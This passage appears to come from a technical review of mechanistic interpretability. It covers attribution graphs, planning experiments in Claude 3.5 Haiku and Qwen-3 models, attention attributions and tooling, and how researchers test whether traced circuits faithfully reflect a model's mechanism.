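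The interventions mostly fit this account. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. However, suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the usual school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not what the graph shows.

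Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature in texts that contain no explicit addition, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. According to the researchers, the year before the journal was founded was 1959, so adding 36 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

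### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the final word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

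They also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to comparison features, which promote phrases such as "like a". The planned ending therefore affected the words leading up to it.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Steering towards another word worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases. With "green" activated, for example, the model followed a first line about a silver moon casting its gentle light with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

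These experiments are good evidence that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Haiku may not have planned.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these successes. Even in those cases, each diagram covers only a small part of the mechanism. This estimate is a personal judgement of something hard to measure, but it gives a more realistic idea of how the method performs than the published examples do.

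### Latent planning in Qwen-3

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for similar planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used ordinary transcoders. They also set two conditions for saying that a model plans a word without writing the plan down:

- Forward planning: an internal representation of the word causes the model to write it at a later position.
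- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write text that prepares for the word.

Being able to read a future word from the activations is not enough to show that the model used that word to prepare the sentence. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that may cause it to write "Austin" later, but it would write "is" even without representing "Austin" first.

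The researchers' simplest test requires a model to prepare for a later word. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a similar test, models smaller than 14B could often work out how many dogs remained but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

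In the 14B model's graph, "accountant" features activate features that promote "an". Ablating the planning features made correct predictions of "an" less likely. On examples that a model got wrong, multiplying the planning features' activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models, so the smaller models seem to have part of the mechanism but don't activate it strongly enough. Neither intervention had much effect on examples that required "a", which the models tend to write by default.

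Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features simply point in a direction that promotes "an". They repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed, so that only the direct effect remained. The effects were much weaker, so part of the original effect passes through later features.

Rhyming gave a different result. Given 985 first lines, the 14B model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. Its graphs show little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that represent an approaching line ending cause attention heads to retrieve the sound from the end of the first line.

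The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another poem. The 14B model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so it meets the condition for forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under the intervention. With the intervention still active, the model was equally likely to complete either line with the new rhyme, so the altered line did not lead into the new rhyme any better than the original did.

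Larger Qwen models showed some planning over short phrases, such as writing "in the" to prepare for "night", but only in a small minority of the couplets. The contrast with Haiku may come from the models' size or training, or from the tools, since the two studies used different kinds of transcoder and different tests. In the Qwen family, forward planning developed earlier than backward planning. Results from one family of models up to 14B can't establish whether this holds more generally, or what much larger models do now.

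### Why an attention head looked where it did

The graphs show what an attention head copied but not why it attended to a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this makes a graph useless. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but not to the fact that 1945 was the correct year.

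Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap with query-key attributions. Before a head turns its scores into weights, each score is a product of the residual stream at the position doing the looking (the query side) and the position being looked at (the key side). If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

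score = sum over i and j of (aᵢ × bⱼ × mᵢⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of a query-side feature, bⱼ is the activation of a key-side feature, and mᵢⱼ depends on the two features' directions and the head's weights. If the activations are 2 and 3 and mᵢⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers list the pairs that contribute most to the score and read the features' labels.

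Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. In a graph of transcoder features, an edge can pass through a chain of heads in several layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers the edge spans. To avoid this, some researchers used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then depends on the heads of a single layer, but paths through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, so those edges may be accurate only for inputs close to the one studied.

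For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Other heads had earlier copied the information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally" by matching features for a first name with features for a title before a name. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common aunt names. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because of self-repair.

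On the multiple-choice question, the heads tended to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the prompt called for a choice between options. Moving these features to a wrong option made the model answer with that option. It remains unclear what activates the features, because error nodes hide some of their inputs.

The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One set of heads becomes active when the stated colour fits the fruit, and another when it doesn't. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first recalls the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated one. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check sums such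 as 18+5=23.

Query-key attributions explain the score for one position, but a head's attention depends on how that score compares with those of all other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" because "Sally" scores high or because every alternative scores low. The method computes the alternatives' scores, but researchers still have to identify the important ones.

### Errors without causes and features that stay off

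Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. On most published graphs, the researchers could still follow the main steps. But they couldn't see what led the model to refuse a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Graphs are therefore most likely to fail on unusual inputs, which include many of the attacks that safety researchers would want to trace.

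A graph also leaves out features that other features have suppressed. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when the researcher already has an idea of what to compare.

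Another problem is that, because of feature splitting, a feature in one graph may not appear in the next. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A larger transcoder leaves less unexplained, but it splits features further, which makes it harder to see what different prompts have in common.

Looking at the weights without a prompt doesn't solve this either. Two features can have a strong virtual weight between them but never be active together, so the weight has no effect. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature were to unrelated features. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active made many more of them understandable. However, this hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time. Studying the weights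 worked better on addition, where the researchers limited them to features active on two-digit sums.

### Grouping features automatically

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that an experienced person can take about two hours to read a graph by hand. Much of the work is deciding which features belong together. The paper's method automates this step with fixed rules, so a researcher can check why each feature is in its group.

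A language model first writes four or five probe prompts that have similar sentence structures and cover the concepts in the original prompt. The program then records where each feature is most active in each probe. One feature in Gemma 2 2B peaked on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

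The rules sort features into four roles:

- those that respond to one particular word
- those that respond to a family of related words
- those that are active across much of the prompt and seem to represent a relation
- those that promote a word about to come.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

On the Dallas prompt, the program placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83. A graph labelled by people had 21 features in five groups and a completeness of 0.70. The comparison slightly favours the program, because keeping about 20 times as many features makes a high completeness score easier to get. It also makes the graph harder to read.

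A more useful test swapped one state for another. Birardi and Paulo suppressed some or all of the feature groups for the original state, city and capital, and activated those for Texas. The model changed its answer to "Austin" for 40 of 49 states when the program made the Texas groups, and for 38 when people made them. Random features never changed it to "Austin". The difference of two states is too small to favour either method, and the program's groups seem about as good as the human ones for this purpose. Both versions used the program's groups for the original state, because no human labels exist for the other 49.

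Across all pairs of states, the swap succeeded 72.8% of the time. With the same rules, the success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These rates are inflated because the program tried several combinations of groups and searched for a suitable strength for each pair. All four tasks involve recalling a fact in two steps, so they don't show whether the rules would work for a graph about planning, arithmetic or refusing a request.

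### circuit-tracer, CLT-Forge and the cost of a graph

Researchers outside Anthropic can build these graphs for open-weights models. The open-source library circuit-tracer, which Hanna and others released in 2025, computes a graph from a trained transcoder, prunes it, and runs interventions on the transcoder's features. Neuronpedia also generates graphs for selected models and displays them in a browser. Birardi and Paulo used it with a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B that has about 2.5 million features.

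Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU for a transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. Once the transcoder is trained, the compute needed for each graph grows in proportion to the number of active features on the prompt.

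Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, software that trains cross-layer transcoders, describes their features automatically and passes them to circuit-tracer. They used it to train a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The activations for this run, from 300 million tokens of text, would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced them to about four.

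Using existing transcoders takes far less compute than training new ones. Hanna and Ameisen report that their Qwen-3 experiments can run on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory and take about one day on a larger one, though they recommend three terabytes of disk space. Ameisen and colleagues say the same steps can produce useful graphs with ordinary transcoders, or even with the model's own neurons. CLT-Forge still freezes attention when it computes a graph, and Draye and colleagues list adding attention attributions as an important next step.

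## Testing whether a traced circuit is the model's own mechanism

A circuit with a good faithfulness score can produce a behaviour after researchers ablate everything else, but the intact model may produce it in a different way. Other nodes may have the same function as those in the circuit, and the score also depends on how researchers do the ablation.

### Completeness and minimality

Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 normally and 0 with every node ablated. A proposed circuit gives 3.6 on its own, so its faithfulness is 90%. Ablating the circuit in the full model lowers the logit difference only to 2.4, so 60% of the behaviour remains. The logit difference should fall close to 0 if the circuit were the whole mechanism, so the researchers must have missed nodes outside the circuit that can produce much of the same behaviour.

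The missed nodes may contribute even when the model runs normally, or they may be backups that contribute more after an ablation, as in self-repair. Measuring their direct effects in the intact model helps distinguish these cases. In either case, ablating the circuit would not get rid of the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it keeps behaving like the full model when both lose the same nodes. Let C be the circuit, M the full model, K any subset of the circuit's nodes and F the average logit difference. Then

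|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. In the example, the gap is |3.6 − 4| = 0.4 when K is empty, which is just the ordinary comparison of the circuit with the model. When K is the whole circuit, the gap is |0 − 2.4| = 2.4.

To test whether a circuit is complete, researchers remove the same subset of nodes from the circuit and from the full model, then measure the gap between their logit differences. The indirect-object circuit has 26 nodes and therefore about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found small gaps. They then built subsets one node at a time, choosing nodes that widened the gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not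 say what they had in common.

A minimal circuit has no unnecessary nodes. Ablating each node on its own would be an unfair test, because a node with a backup would look unnecessary. The definition therefore allows the researcher to ablate some other nodes, K, first. A node v belongs in the circuit if, for some choice of K,

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Every head in the indirect-object circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some K. This is a low bar, though it does suggest that none of the heads is irrelevant.

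Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is the better explanation. However, it was easy to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because removing even random subsets of its heads from both the circuit and the full model produced large gaps between their logit differences.

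### How the ablation changes the score

In a language model, researchers have to make several choices before they can measure faithfulness at all. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which values to use as replacements
- which token positions to ablate
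- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

The seven earlier studies that they compared used seven different combinations.

They then repeated the test on which the indirect-object circuit had scored 87%. The original test ablated nodes at particular token positions, replacing each node's activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

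| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specified ones | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the averages | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the subject's name first | Higher |
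| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, the latter meaning that the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. Ablating edges at the specified positions gave a median well above 100%. This result is the most problematic for the original circuit because Miller and colleagues consider that version of the test the closest match to what Wang and colleagues claimed.

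The last row of the table concerns the order of averaging and dividing, which can change the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. But dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

The average score can therefore be good even when scores on some prompts are far too high or too low. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme scores are probably weak evidence about the circuit. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000% because the denominator is tiny. But even the middle half of the scores, which excludes these extremes, spanned up to 50 percentage points,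 so the circuit often failed to match the model on a given prompt.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer, built by hand rather than trained, that calculates what share of the preceding characters are x's. One of its edges carries only each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so under that ablation the circuit does need the edge.

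This explains why ACDC, when tested on two such models, recovered their circuits perfectly with zero ablation but poorly with corrupted activations. The circuits treated as correct in those tests contained the edges necessary under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the edges necessary under corrupted activations, ACDC and two other search methods that they had adapted to work on edges recovered the circuits perfectly.

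The same applies to identifying indirect objects. Zero ablation tests whether the circuit can predict that a name comes next as well as choose the right name. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names. Both are reasonable to study, but a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher states which one it measures.

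### Six circuits under stricter tests

A score of 87% also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should do better than the model about as often as it does worse. The researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
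- Independence: with the circuit ablated, the rest of the model's performance should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied these tests to two circuits that people had built into tiny transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones.

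| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x's (built in) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Reversing a sequence (built in) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction, which continues a repeated sequence | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect objects in GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
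| Later years in GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The induction and Python circuits come from very small models, so both circuits from an ordinary language model failed everything.

The equivalence test is strict enough to reject a circuit that almost matches the model. If a circuit's logit difference were 3.55 whenever the model's was 3.56, it would do worse on every prompt and fail, although most researchers would be happy with so close a match. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that there was no clear evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

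The failures on minimality are more informative because they show how much of each circuit is unnecessary. Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important. The circuit for later years could lose about half of its edges, and the indirect-object circuit about 20%, without becoming less faithful. This fits with ACDC, which found a circuit for later years about a quarter the size of the manual one.

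They also compared each circuit with random ones, which is an easier test to pass. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Python circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. Even a very large random circuit can do badly because it is likely to miss an essential edge. If a mechanism needs 50 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit will contain all 50 only about once in 200 attempts.

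Ablating each of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating the same number of edges outside it. But when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, ablating either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. The damage from ablating a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the mechanism the circuit contains.

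These results suggest that researchers had found parts of GPT-2 that matter far more for these tasks than expected by chance, but had not identified exactly which parts perform them.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far treat a circuit as a list of nodes or edges. A full explanation also describes what each node represents, and those descriptions can be wrong even when the circuit has the right nodes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a way to test the nodes and their descriptions together. It swaps a node's activation between inputs that match in every respect the node supposedly represents. If the explanation is right, the swap should not worsen the model's performance.

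Suppose a network receives three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D combines the two answers. A fourth node, C, supposedly doesn't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test works as follows:

1. Replace A's activation with its value on another input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
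2. Replace B's activation with its value on a different input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. Replace C's activation with its value on any random input.
4. Compute D from these replacements and see whether the network still gives the right answer.

If A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, changing that number from 5 to 8 won't affect A's activation. If A detects odd numbers instead, its activation will change and the network may get the answer wrong.

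In a deeper network, the method repeats this at every step back to the input. If a node is hypothesized to depend on two earlier nodes, their activations come from two separate runs, each of which may itself combine activations from several prompts. Testing one explanation in the study involved mixing up to 51 inputs in a single run. The researchers repeat the procedure with many random choices and report how much of the model's performance remains. Ordinary ablation with activations from other prompts is a special case in which the hypothesis is only that a node doesn't matter.

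Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The researchers had already worked out by other means that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They scored this explanation on a scale where 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. The explanation scored 88% when it specified how the first two heads do their checks, 84% when it specified how the third head does its check instead, and 72% when it specified all three.

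These scores fall because a more detailed explanation permits more swaps, which gives it more chances to fail. A very vague explanation would get a nearly perfect score. So scores are comparable only when the explanations are about equally specific.

The second experiment studied induction heads in a two-layer model. The usual account, in which these heads match only the current token, recovered 35% of performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens, letting more information through from the first layer, and treating three first-layer heads separately. Part of the gain may come from the revised account ruling out fewer routes through the network, but the 35% score shows that the usual account leaves out a lot.

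A bad explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. If every text about football in the dataset contains the word "goal", the method can't distinguish a node that detects the sport from one that detects the word, because both descriptions permit the same swaps. An explanation can also score too well when it omits nodes that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. The method swaps only between exact matches, so it is awkward to use on a node that represents a continuous quantity. Temperatures of 20.1 and 20.2 degrees might be interchangeable in practice, but the method would not swap them.

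Few researchers took up the method. In a later comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gives several reasons, including that it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they are. The results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability, and he doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Another commenter replies that researchers have used the method with some success on small models, and that an existing explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic held up well. The two views are compatible, since neither commenter gives an example of an explanation of a large model that passed the test.

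### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when an explanation passes a test perfectly, other explanations may pass it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

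A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true. These algorithms produce the same output, and the purpose of interpretability is to find out which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues listed every subnetwork that computes XOR correctly when the rest of the network is deleted, and found 85. They then listed every consistent way to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates. Each subnetwork had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

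The number is so large partly because one neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only activations above 1.5 do. Each interpretation leads to a different interpretation of the neurons after it.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. Swapping a step's value between inputs had to have the effect expected under the algorithm every time. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found a combined total of 159 different ways to place them in the network.

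The median number of explanations rose sharply as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It went from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks.

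Researchers can't count every valid circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Some of these rival explanations barely differ. A subnetwork that works with or without one harmless edge counts twice, and the search for subnetworks did not test whether the network would fail without them. Tests of completeness and minimality would probably rule out many. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they see little reason to reject an explanation just because it has one more node than another. It is unknown whether the problem is as bad in transformers, and they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear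 in larger models should show why.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation, which posit different things but make identical predictions. Similarly, two accounts of a network may be equally good if both predict what it will do and show how to change it.

This works as long as the accounts agree on the inputs where someone wants to use them. The XOR network has only four basic inputs, so the researchers could check them all. In a language model, two circuits may match the model equally well on 15 sentence templates but disagree on a sixteenth. Uniqueness therefore matters more to researchers who care about rare or unfamiliar inputs than to those who want to adjust a behaviour they can test directly.

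### Patching through a dormant direction

Successfully changing a model's behaviour is also weaker evidence about its mechanism than it seems. Researchers often patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, instead of a whole node. They may use gradient descent to find a direction whose patch changes the answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov and others, shows that such a patch can work even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

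Let a and b be a node's activation vectors on two prompts, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching from the first prompt into the second along v gives

b + (a · v − b · v) × v

Suppose the node has two entries, with a = (4, 0) and b = (0, 0), and only the second entry affects later layers. The first entry differs between the prompts but is disconnected from the output. The second entry could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on both prompts. So patching either entry alone has no effect on the answer.

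Now take the direction halfway between them, v = (0.71, 0.71). The dot products are 2.83 and 0, so the patched activation is about (2, 2). The output changes because the second entry is now 2, a value it has on neither prompt. A researcher who ran only this patch could wrongly conclude that the model stores the difference between the prompts along v. Patching the whole node as well would reveal the mistake, because that gives (4, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

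MLP blocks have many directions where this can happen. If a block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. The paper reports a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small. It seemed to store which name came first in an indirect-object sentence, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit.

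The paper also applies the argument to edits that change a fact by slightly adjusting a model's weights. Other researchers had found that such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. An edit could do this by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. The paper also finds a direction in the residual stream that carries the same information about name order, and supports this finding with further experiments on the mechanism, so it does not reject directions altogether.

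In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to the word "illusion". They had developed the search method that Makelov et al. criticise. They think activations will nearly always vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, and that this is simply a fact about how the network represents things.

They also argue that the paper's test rejects good directions. The test removes the part of a direction that later layers ignore, patches along what is left, and classes the direction as an illusion if most of the effect disappears. Their example is a network with three hidden units, whose activations are x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output, so its direction, (0, 0, 1), is a good one. Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2).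 When x changes from 1 to 5, patching along the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the remaining part moves it only to 1.8.

This result depends on the length of the remaining part, which is about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this part, and they expect the rescaling to strengthen their case. But rescaling it to a length of 1 gives (0, 0.89, 0.45), and a patch along that direction moves the output all the way to 5. The correct direction then passes the test, but so does the misleading one, because only one direction can affect a network with a single output. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the test works in a language model.

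Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. The patches in GPT-2's MLP layers switched the model to the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas a direction in the residual stream did so in about 70%. The original paper relied on how far the logit difference fell, but a large fall can leave the answer unchanged. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name gets the rest, the gap between them halves but the model still chooses the same name. In the experiments on facts, the researchers also fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return the other answer.

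The mathematical warning still holds, but there is limited evidence that such directions often mislead careful researchers. Researchers would catch many bad cases if they tested a direction on examples not used to find it and counted how often the answer actually changes.

### Attribution graphs and prediction on new cases

Another weakness of an attribution graph is that it describes a replacement model with constant error terms. If someone changes a feature, these terms don't adjust, so the replacement may respond differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same perturbations in both models and compared the effects. The effects agreed best in the layers just after the perturbation and less well in later layers, as small differences built up. This supports short paths in a graph more than long ones.

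Another approach is to ignore faithfulness and ask whether an explanation helps with something practical, as Shlegeris recommends in his comment on causal scrubbing. In the two best examples so far, Gao and colleagues predicted mistakes on long nested lists, and Wang and colleagues predicted mistakes on repeated names. The nested-list prediction is better evidence because it follows from a specific step in the circuit.

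Predictions from attribution graphs can be accurate even if the graphs' edges are wrong. Suppose a program is trained to flag a model's wrong coding answers from their graphs. Unfamiliar code tends to produce more error nodes, and models probably make more mistakes on it. The program could therefore do well by measuring how much of each graph consists of error nodes, rather than by detecting a faulty step. A program that flags written reasoning which doesn't match the model's computation could succeed in a similar way.

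Researchers can compare how well the graphs predict mistakes against two baselines, the model's confidence in its own answer and a classifier trained directly on the activations. If the graphs predict mistakes better than both, and shuffling the edges makes the predictions worse, then the edges contain information about mistakes. That would be enough for a warning system. To show that the graph has the right mechanism, researchers would still have to repair the supposed faulty step in the original model and check that the resulting code is correct.
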